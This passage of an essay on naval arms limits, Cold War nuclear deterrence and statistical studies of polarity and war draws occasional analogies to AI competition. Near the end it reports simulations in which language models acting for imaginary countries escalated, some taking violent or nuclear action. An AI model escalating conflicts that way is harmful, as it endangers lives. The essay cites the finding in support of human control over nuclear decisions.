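| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty set eventual limits on the total capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. At 35,000 tons per ship, the United States and Britain could each have fifteen ships, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

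The powers also agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions, including two new British ships and some French and Italian replacements. After the ten years, they could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. They had six months to disable the surplus ships in the first round of scrapping, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or, in a few cases, turn them into targets. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after any member gave notice.

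Japan objected to a limit of 60 per cent of American strength and asked for 70. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that margin, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times, well above it.

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in Guam or the Philippines, and Britain could not strengthen its base in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same restriction in Formosa (now Taiwan) and several smaller island groups. The ban did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands. An American fleet would have to fight far from a well-equipped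 base, which gave Japan much of the security it had sought from the higher ratio. Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse money for the bases anyway.

### Reading Japan's cables

American code-breakers under Herbert Yardley also helped Hughes by reading Japan's diplomatic cables. On 28 November they intercepted Tokyo's instructions for retreating in stages. The delegates were to ask for 70 per cent, then 65. If that failed, they could accept 60, provided Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu* and got limits on Pacific defences. Tokyo wanted to avoid a fourth position, Hughes's original 60 per cent without these concessions. By 10 December it had given up on 70.

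*The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, credits the cables with helping negotiators bring Japan down to its minimum. But Hughes did not push Japan to its fourth position. The final bargain matches Tokyo's third, because Japan kept the *Mutsu* and got its limits on fortifications.

Hughes could also have learned much of this without the cables. Markle finds that the American ambassador in Tokyo was reporting that Japan's government wanted a deal, and that Hughes hardly changed the plan he had made before the conference. In Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, the historian John Ferris adds that The New York Times had guessed Japan's breaking point. The cables probably gave Hughes the confidence to hold out, but his bargaining position was strong without them. Katō warned Tokyo on 1 December that a naval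 race would leave Japan with less than 60 per cent.

### Easy to count, harder to weigh

Battleships suited a treaty because there were few enough for the signatories to list by name all seventy that they were keeping. As in the nineteenth century, battleships were also slow to build and hard to hide, because each needed a very long slipway and guns and armour that only a few factories could make. Rivals would probably notice a secret one in time to respond, so the treaty could work without inspectors. Members only had to tell one another when they laid down and completed each replacement, and report its displacement, length, width and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline).

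A foreign observer could count hulls but could not easily weigh them. A ship's displacement in tons, the weight of water it pushes aside, is roughly

length × width × draught × fullness ÷ 35

with the dimensions in feet. Fullness is the share of a rectangular box of those dimensions that the underwater hull fills, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about one ton. For a ship 700 feet long, 100 wide and 30 deep, with a fullness of 0.6, the result is 36,000 tons. If the true draught is 33 feet, the result is 39,600. A government could therefore hide a tenth of a battleship's weight in three feet of water.

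Several governments exceeded the limits on individual ships. Japan's *Myōkō* and Italy's *Zara* cruiser classes were well over the permitted 10,000 tons. The United States rated its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons although they displaced about 36,000, relying on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. These excesses improved particular ships but did not overturn the balance between fleets.

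Japan began building the most famous secret ship of the period, the giant battleship *Yamato*, in November 1937. This did not violate the treaty, which had already expired. But the ship shows the limits of outside observation, because the Americans and British did not know how large its guns were.

### Cruisers, carriers and the London treaty

The Washington treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. Cruisers of the maximum size soon became the norm, since no navy wanted to face them with smaller ones. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, whereas the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

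The treaty limited each navy's total aircraft carrier tonnage, but it also helped navies build carriers by letting each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward the total, so Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to qualify for this exemption.

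The London treaty of April 1930 closed this loophole by counting carriers of every size. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service. The three countries also accepted the limits on their smaller warships given in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from those limits.

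| Type | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Under a compromise on heavy cruisers, the United States agreed to delay its last three ships and so planned to have only 150,000 tons by 1935. Japan would have 72 per cent of the American tonnage when the powers next met, although the Americans could still say they had held to 60 per cent. British code-breakers were reading almost all the Japanese delegation's messages and knew that Tokyo's civilian leaders wanted a settlement.

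France and Italy did not join these limits. Britain feared that either might outbuild it, so the treaty let any of the three powers exceed its allowance if a country outside the limits built new ships. The other two could then expand in proportion. The limits did not cover surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built small torpedo boats that carried too many weapons for their size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934, and most of its crew died.

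### Japan leaves

Japanese naval officers disagreed about what their fleet was for. One group wanted it to deter the United States and thought even an unequal limit protected Japan, which could never win a building race against American industry. Another group, led by Admiral Katō Kanji of the naval staff, expected to fight the Americans and believed Japan could reach 70 per cent of American strength by building freely. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the second group in 1930. The naval staff accused him of usurping the military's right of command, and in November a nationalist shot him, leading to his death the following year.

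In 1931, Yardley published a book about his code-breaking. Ferris argues that it helped discredit the Washington agreement in Japan and cast doubt on the competence and patriotism of the liberals who had made it. That September, Japanese officers began the conquest of Manchuria. The navy then forced many supporters of the treaties into retirement.

In 1934 talks, Japan asked for a common upper limit for all three navies. According to an American record from the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Japanese ambassador in London was confident that his country would never build up to this limit, but thought that winning the principle of equality would make a tremendous difference at home. In a note to the US government, Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, called for the "discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty would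 end two years later.

Britain's Lord Monsell objected that a country with worldwide responsibilities needed more ships than one that could keep its whole fleet near home, according to *Impasse Reached* (Papers Past). If Britain kept nine of its fifteen battleships in Europe, for example, it could send six to face Japan's nine. With equal fleets, those six would face fifteen. So the 5:3 ratio, which looked humiliating in Tokyo, could already leave Japan stronger in its own waters.

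Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March that limited the size of ships but set no ratios. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington treaty expired.

### What the treaty achieved

One argument for the treaty is that Britain, the United States and Japan laid down no capital ships between the end of 1922 and the start of 1937. In 1922, Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister and finance minister, said that the agreement left money for other purposes. Relations between the three powers also improved in the 1920s. How much money the treaty saved is uncertain, though, because all three governments were under pressure to cut spending and Congress might have abandoned much of the American building programme anyway.

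Sceptics say that the treaty only recorded a political settlement and ended when that settlement broke down. The timing supports them, since the treaty lasted while Japanese governments wanted to cooperate with Britain and the United States, and ended after Japan set out to conquer parts of China. Takahashi continued to resist higher military spending until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. But the treaty also affected Japanese politics, because it gave moderate governments a reason to restrain the navy, and its 60 per cent ratio gave their opponents a grievance.

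Others argue that the treaty left the democracies weaker. The best evidence concerns Britain, which made concessions on cruisers in 1930 that Ferris thinks crippled its sea power in the long run. The argument is less convincing for the United States, which did not build up to its own limits in the 1920s. Ferris estimates that this reduced the real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan to almost 5:4.5:3. Congress could have built more cruisers and carriers but chose not to. The ban on Pacific fortifications hurt American defences in the Philippines and Guam, but only to the extent that Congress would otherwise have paid for fortifications there.

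A fixed ratio between unequal powers can last while the weaker one expects to do worse without it. Katō Tomosaburō believed in 1921 that Japan would do worse without a ratio, but by 1930 Katō Kanji did not. Any member could request a review of the treaty if its security needs changed, but amendments required mutual agreement. A country that wanted a larger share therefore had to get the consent of those who benefited from the existing ratio, or leave the treaty.

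Limiting battleships could still have been useful even though navies moved into cruisers. Suppose a navy plans to spend 10 units of money on battleships, each buying one unit of strength, and a treaty cuts this to 4. If it spends 3 of the 6 units saved on cruisers, which provide 60 per cent as much strength for the money, its rivals face a combined strength of 5.8 instead of 10, and its government keeps the other 3. But if new technology made the unrestricted weapon provide 1.5 times as much strength as battleships for the money, spending all 6 on it would give the navy a total strength of 13, more than it had planned before the treaty. Better software could weaken limits on AI chips in a similar way.

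The negotiators of 1922 foresaw part of this problem and provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical changes. In 1930 negotiators extended the limits to more kinds of ship, but they still measured fleets mainly by tonnage, and an aircraft carrier of a given tonnage was becoming far more dangerous than it had been when they set the limits.

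## How two nuclear superpowers avoided war with each other

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals from about 1947 to 1989 and never went to war with each other, although they distrusted each other at least as much as Germany and Russia had in 1914. Until 1972 no treaty limited the size of their nuclear forces. Writers usually give two reasons for the peace. There were only two great powers, which made the contest easier to follow, and each came to have nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker. These explanations are separate, because a rivalry between two powers need not involve nuclear weapons, and more than two powers can have them. Anyone who expects an AI contest between the United States and China to stay peaceful simply because it has two sides is relying only on the first explanation.

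### Two powers or five

Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that when there are only two great powers, each knows who threatens it and who will have to respond. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Truman could not dismiss the invasion as a distant quarrel the way Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938. When there are several great powers, each may leave the response to another, and an aggressor may hope that its opponents won't unite, as Bethmann did in 1914 and Hitler did later. Waltz (2000) adds that governments find it harder to judge relative strength as the number of powers grows.

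Two dominant powers can also risk restraining their allies. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, hoping the United States would have to accept the attack. Instead, the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain, which soon gave up the operation. The United States could do this because Britain and France needed its protection far more than it needed theirs. In 1914, Germany needed Austria-Hungary too much to treat it that way.

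Waltz concedes that two rivals tend to overreact because each treats the other's gain as its own loss, but he prefers this to the miscalculation he expects among several powers. He also argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer disputes because their economies had little to do with each other. That part of his argument does not apply to the United States and China, which trade heavily and quarrel over chips.

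Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. A system of n powers has

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. Two powers form one pair and five powers form ten. With ten relationships, a state's opponent on one issue may be its ally on another, so hostility is less likely to harden. Each state must also divide its attention. A single rival can get all of it, but four rivals get a quarter each on average, and Deutsch and Singer thought that a state had to give a rival some minimum share before the two would drift towards war. Waltz's reply, as Wayman summarises it, was that governments with divided attention miscalculate.

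The number of pairs alone can't show whether adding powers makes war less likely, because each extra pair could also go to war. Five powers form ten pairs, so if each pair had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of war each year, moving from two powers to five would raise the yearly chance of at least one war from 0.5 to 4.9 per cent. The move would reduce the risk only if it made each relationship roughly ten times safer. Deutsch and Singer also noted that their argument left out radical changes in weapons, so it has little bearing on two states that can destroy each other.

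### Mutual assured destruction

Nuclear deterrence works by making an attack not worth the risk, even when the attacker would probably get away with it. Suppose a government values conquering a neighbour at 10 and losing its own cities at −1,000. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1 per cent. This is why Waltz thinks deterrence is easier than most strategists believe. The defender can deter an attack without proving that it would retaliate, as long as the attacker can't rule it out.

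Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side could still devastate the other after absorbing the other's best first strike. To retaliate, a country needs enough weapons to survive the attack and get through the enemy's defences, and the forces operating them must receive their orders. In the 1950s both countries relied mainly on bombers, which might not survive an attack if they were parked at a few known airfields. The United States began sending nuclear missiles to sea in submarines in 1960 and soon put others in underground silos. The Soviet Union did the same on a large scale later in the 1960s. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of a thousand missiles, a hundred would still be left for retaliation.

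The period before both forces were secure was more dangerous, because fear alone could cause a war. Let w be the chance that the other side is about to attack, F the loss from a war in which you strike first, and S the loss from one in which you are struck first. If peace costs nothing, striking first reduces your expected loss when

wS > F, or w > F ÷ S

With F at 20 and S at 100, a government should attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent. Each side knows its rival can make the same calculation, and so has more reason to fear an attack. If secure forces raise F to 95, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and a frightened government can still have reason to wait.

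### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, secretly sent shorter-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this shortage and partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, while Soviet crews were still building them.

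President John F. Kennedy's advisers argued in secret for almost a week, and many at first wanted an air strike. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and announced it on 22 October. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to think, and Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back.

The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb any missile battery that did this, but he held off. Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer aboard, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling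 with him, talked him out of it. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this story.

That evening the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The United States would also promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. He had not consulted Castro, and Washington did not tell the Turks about the bargain. As Waltz's theory predicts, the two powers could settle the crisis without involving their allies.

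Fear of escalation made both leaders look for a way out. Kennedy had a large lead in nuclear weapons but did not believe it would protect American cities, which is good evidence that even unlikely retaliation can deter. But the Americans did not know that the Soviets had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, some four times the American estimate, and nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. American forces were preparing an invasion that might have met both. Dean Acheson, who had favoured an air strike, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Kennedy's caution left fewer opportunities for a fatal mistake, but neither leader controlled what happened aboard B-59.

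### A false alarm in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were already very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real.

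Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, told his superiors that the warning of five incoming American missiles was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new warning system. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently fooled the satellites.

It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. He could not have launched anything himself, and if he had confirmed the attack, his commanders might still have waited for radar confirmation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have ordered retaliation based on a single warning system, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Petrov did keep a false report of an attack from reaching anxious leaders who would have had very little time to check it.

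By 1983 missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos, and both countries kept the option of launching before enemy warheads arrived. Secure forces should have made such haste unnecessary, since a government that can retaliate after an attack doesn't need to launch on a warning.

### How a clean record can hide risk

If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is

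1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of war between the superpowers were 1 per cent a year, the chance of war over 45 years would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36 per cent. There would still be a 64 per cent chance of no war, and people could easily mistake that luck for safety.

Forty-five years without war is evidence against very high estimates of the annual risk. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be only one in ten. But the record is only weak evidence that the risk was low rather than moderate. Someone who initially thought 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent a year equally likely should, after those 45 years, favour the lower figure by only about 60 to 40.

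The near misses provide evidence about the risk of war that the absence of war alone does not, but it is hard to say how close they came. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If he was right, the two weeks of the crisis carried as much risk as 40 to 70 years at 1 per cent a year.

### The agreements of 1972

Rivals struggle to agree on arms limits when one is far ahead, because the weaker side does not want to lock in its disadvantage and the stronger side has little reason to accept limits if it expects to keep its lead. By 1970 both obstacles were smaller. The United States had stopped adding land-based missile launchers in 1967, and the Soviet Union now had more of them. Each country also had forces that the other could not expect to destroy in a single attack. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet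 leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Interim Agreement capped missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences indefinitely.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
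| Missile-defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptor missiles in total | 200 | 200 |

The 1972 caps on launchers seem to favor the Soviet Union, but they left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had more. The United States was also ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Each side could therefore point to something in which it led, unlike Japan, which had seen its smaller share of battleships in 1922 as a mark of inferiority.

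Missile defences protect people, but they can also give a country more reason to attack first. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop a retaliation by the missiles that survived a first strike. Two hundred interceptors could do little against a thousand missiles, but they might stop most of the hundred that survived. The country's rival would have to build more missiles to compensate. When American officials made this argument for limiting defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it, but his government accepted limits five years later.

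Under both agreements, each country checked the other with satellites instead of inspectors on the ground, and promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide its launchers. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, the historian John Lewis Gaddis saw this tacit consent to satellite surveillance as important in keeping the peace. Relying on satellites also meant that the Soviet Union did not have to admit foreigners to its secret sites, a requirement that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

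Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries added thousands of warheads over the next decade, much as navies had turned to cruisers after 1922. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced inspections on the ground. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

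The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The superpowers had also avoided war before 1972, so it is hard to show that arms control made war less likely, though Fujimoto and Benz maintain that it demonstrably did. The agreements did make the competition more predictable, and they show that rivals who do not trust each other can accept limits when each can see whether the other is complying and could survive if the other cheated.

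### Were nuclear weapons necessary?

Gaddis named these decades the "long peace". In a 1986 article that International Policy Digest quotes, he called them the century's "longest period of stability in relations among the great powers." He credited bipolarity and nuclear weapons, but also satellites and unwritten rules that the superpowers learned over time. Each avoided direct combat with the other and tolerated the other's sphere of influence.

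Both superpowers hid direct combat between their forces in the Korean War to keep up these rules. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept quiet because they feared public pressure to widen the war.

Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons, because the two world wars had shown how ruinous a long conventional war would be. Both superpowers were also fairly content with their positions after 1945, and Soviet leaders knew what American factories could produce. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth, since anyone at all satisfied with life would avoid both. Mueller (2018) still thought that nuclear weapons had not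 transformed international politics, and put the cost of the American arsenal during the Cold War at $5 trillion to $10 trillion.

Waltz objects that people had already learned by 1918 how ruinous a great war was, yet Europe was at war again 21 years later. He adds that without nuclear weapons, leaders can believe both that they might win and that they could bear to lose. Mueller can answer that one aggressive leader, Hitler, drove Europe into the second war and that the Soviet leaders were more cautious, which would mean that the peace depended partly on who was in charge.

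Other critics question the evidence. Siverson and Ward, in *The Long Peace*, warn that selection bias can produce misleading findings and that researchers tend to study the outbreak of wars instead of comparing war with peace. Wilson (2008) argues that what little clear evidence exists contradicts nuclear deterrence. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although Israel probably had the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. These cases show that nuclear weapons don't deter every attack, but they don't refute Waltz's narrower claim, because none of the attackers tried to conquer a nuclear power's homeland.

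One way to separate the effects of nuclear weapons from those of bipolarity is to compare periods when the number of powers was the same but their weapons differed. The worst direct confrontations, over Berlin and Cuba, came before both sides had secure nuclear forces, and later ones were milder. This suggests that secure forces made a difference beyond the number of powers. However, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow notes that Hans Morgenthau did not think the world was bipolar until the mid-1950s at the earliest, which would leave less than a decade for this comparison.

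The second comparison is with the period after the Cold War, when bipolarity had ended but the nuclear weapons remained. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, feared that Europe would become less stable without the Cold War's two blocs. Wars followed in Yugoslavia and later in Ukraine, but no great powers have fought each other directly. American primacy may explain some of this peace. Still, the peace has outlasted bipolarity by more than thirty years, so it probably never depended on bipolarity alone. Waltz himself doubted in 1988 that it did.

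### The wars the superpowers fought elsewhere

Waltz wrote that two rivals who overreacted to each other would at worst waste money on arms and possibly fight limited wars. The wars were limited only from the superpowers' point of view. By most estimates, at least two million people died in Korea. Probably as many died in Vietnam, where the Soviet Union armed the communist side against American troops. The United States armed Afghan rebels against the Soviet army from 1979 to 1989, in a war that killed perhaps a million Afghans. In Angola the superpowers supplied opposing sides, and Cuba sent tens of thousands of soldiers.

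Secure nuclear forces may have made some of these wars easier to start. If neither superpower will risk its own cities over a distant country, each can intervene there without much fear that the other will attack it directly. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The superpowers' rivalry also gave each side in almost any local conflict a patron, whose support could keep the war going long after the combatants would otherwise have run out of weapons.

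Waltz admired the power over allies that the United States showed at Suez, but the superpowers also used their power more harshly. In November 1956, as the United States forced Britain and France to stop, Soviet troops crushed the revolt in Hungary, and the United States did nothing effective to help the Hungarians. The United States had already helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. A civil war that began in Guatemala in 1960 killed about 200,000 people. The major powers avoided war with each other during the long peace, but little restrained them in their treatment of weaker countries.

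### Could AI expose hidden forces?

Missile submarines and mobile launchers are secure only while the enemy cannot find them. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, considers whether very advanced AI could locate submarines from tiny temperature changes or wakes in the water, and mobile launchers from better analysis of sensor data. AI could also help hide them, for example by controlling swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The article predicts that both sides will keep adapting and that any lead will be short and hard to judge.

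A government that wrongly thought it could find every enemy submarine could also be dangerous, because it would see less risk in striking first. Its rival might respond by preparing to launch on warning or by automating retaliation. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on launch authority if an attack kills the leadership. The United States and China have both committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions.

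Some experimental evidence supports that commitment. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five models in a 2024 experiment escalated, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, and a prompted simulation doesn't closely reproduce a government in a crisis. But Petrov rejected his computer's warning partly because he knew how a real attack was likely to begin, and an automated system would need to be able to discount sensor readings on similar grounds.

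## What counts of wars show about polarity and peace

Comparing the Cold War with the years before and after it gives only two or three cases, so political scientists have also measured the distribution of power over long periods and counted the wars that followed. They disagree about which number of powers is the most peaceful. The clearest pattern is that the largest wars, the two world wars, both began when no two states held most of the major powers' strength, but two wars are slim evidence for a rule.

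### Opposite results in two centuries

J. David Singer and Karl Deutsch had argued that several powers were safer than two. Singer later tested this claim with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty and Major Power War, 1820-1965* (1972). They measured at roughly five-year intervals how unequally the major powers shared their total capabilities, and compared this with the amount of war that followed. They counted war in nation-months, so three states fighting for ten months count as thirty.

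If N powers have shares s₁ to s_N of the total, the index of concentration is

√[(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N² − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

The index is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one has everything. If two of five powers hold 35 per cent each and the others 10 per cent each, the index is about 0.31. If one power holds 44 per cent and the other four 14 per cent each, it is 0.30. The index measures inequality well but barely distinguishes a bipolar system from a unipolar one.

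Singer and his co-authors found that there was less war in the nineteenth century when the major powers were roughly equal, but less war in the twentieth when power was concentrated. They thought uncertainty might explain both results, because governments that can't predict who would win a war may become cautious or may miscalculate. But they took only one reading every five years, which gave them about fifteen observations per century, and the world wars account for a large part of the fighting in the twentieth-century data.

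Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and rarer when it was very even or very concentrated. This pattern could reconcile the two results, because people who each saw only one side of the curve would reach opposite conclusions about whether concentration brings war.

The reconciliation isn't perfect. According to Wayman, concentration was at its lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, when Mansfield's curve would predict few wars. But Mansfield counted how many wars began, so even an enormous war counts only once.

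### Frequent wars and large wars

Wayman's results differ for the frequency of wars and their size. He called the distribution of power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By that rule, power was multipolar for 34 per cent of the years from 1815 to 1965, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars began in those years, a difference small enough to be chance. But three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, compared with a quarter of those that began under bipolarity. This gap shrinks with other cut-offs.

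His rule also classifies about a hundred of those 150 years as bipolar. At most twenty of them fall in the Cold War, so most are in periods that historians usually call multipolar. Waltz thought bipolarity began after 1945, so the result does not straightforwardly confirm his theory.

*War in the modern great power system* (Levy 2014, first published in 1983) covers a much longer period, from 1495 to 1975. Levy found that the nineteenth century was exceptionally peaceful, although Europe had several great powers throughout. He also found that a war makes other wars more likely while it lasts, but not after it ends. He found no evidence that fighting a war makes states less willing to fight another, which weakens the argument that exhaustion kept the peace after the Napoleonic Wars.

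Ted Hopf studied Europe between 1495 and 1559 because the period contained both multipolarity and bipolarity. The level of instability stayed the same when the number of powers changed. He attributes the instability to the balance between attack and defence, including what leaders believed about that balance and how easily a conqueror could use captured resources. He also objects that Waltz relied on only three periods: the years before World War I, the years before World War II, and the Cold War.

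Alliances are even harder to count than powers. Wayman's finding that two opposing blocs make war more likely holds only for the twentieth century. In the nineteenth, wars tended to follow the loosening of alliances. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, counted alliance clusters among all states and found more war in the twentieth century when there were more clusters. In his data for 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed their own cluster, which counted as much as NATO. By his measure, the 1950s were among the most multipolar decades in the record, but by Wayman's they were the most bipolar since Napoleon.

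### Do states combine against a would-be hegemon?

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases beyond modern Europe, covering more than two thousand years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Some systems stayed divided, and in others one state took over. Modern European history made it easy to believe that states reliably combine against any power that threatens to dominate them, because coalitions there defeated Napoleon and, twice, Germany.

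*Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) begins its case studies with Assyria between 900 and 600 BCE. A coalition of kings fought the Assyrians at Qarqar, in Syria, in 853 BCE and seems to have held them back for a time, but Assyria went on to conquer most of the region and, briefly, Egypt. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BCE, partly by making separate deals with states that might have joined forces against it.

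A coalition against a conqueror is a public good of the kind Snidal analysed, so each neighbour would prefer the others to do the fighting. A conqueror can also fail without facing a coalition, because it can't govern what it has taken or because new states join the system from outside. Wohlforth and his co-authors think balance-of-power theories neglect these causes.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post, summarises a review of four books. The reviewer concludes that strong versions of the theory can't survive the evidence, but accepts that a weak version might. So it would be unwise to assume that other countries would unite in time to stop a state whose lead in AI kept growing. Europe's record is encouraging, but Qin's rivals failed to unite in time even though they had good reason to.

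### Could the long peace be luck?

Large wars became rarer after the Second World War. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asks whether this could have happened by chance. He uses the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War Project lists from 1823 to 2003, and counts the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years.

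Clauset then simulated alternative histories, keeping the year in which each war began but drawing its size at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so a lull like the one after 1939 is ordinary.

Long lulls are common because the sizes of wars vary so much. The smallest war on the list killed 1,000 people in battle, the minimum for inclusion, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, proposed in the 1940s that the chance of a war with x deaths is proportional to

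x^(−α)

Clauset estimates the power-law exponent α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 deaths. With that exponent, wars above any given size in this range are only 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. A run of small wars therefore gives little assurance that the next will be small. Assuming the frequency and size distribution of wars have not changed since 1823, Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

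His 62 per cent is the chance that such a lull would appear anywhere in the record. If the 24 large wars had been scattered at random over all 181 years, the chance of five or fewer falling in the 64 years after 1939 would be about 10 per cent. This is better evidence of a real change, but it is still weak. People also chose the dividing line after seeing the world wars, which makes the calm that followed look more unusual than it was.

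Although chance could explain the lull, the underlying rate of large wars may still have fallen. If the rate had halved in 1940, we would expect about five large wars by 2003, and five occurred. Clauset says that his analysis excludes only a dramatic change. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, the lull would take roughly another century after 2003 to become statistically significant by the usual standard.

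Clauset's count also covers wars between any states, but the argument about polarity mostly concerns major powers. Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia saw more wars, and Clauset suggests that these changes may have cancelled out in the world total. A real peace among the major powers could therefore fail to show up in his figures.

Whether even that peace held depends on what counts as a war. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) describes a new list of wars that he and two colleagues compiled using a threshold of 500 battle deaths. It includes several wars after 1945 that the standard list omits, such as those between China and Taiwan in the 1950s. It also counts the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, so by its coding the two superpowers did fight each other.

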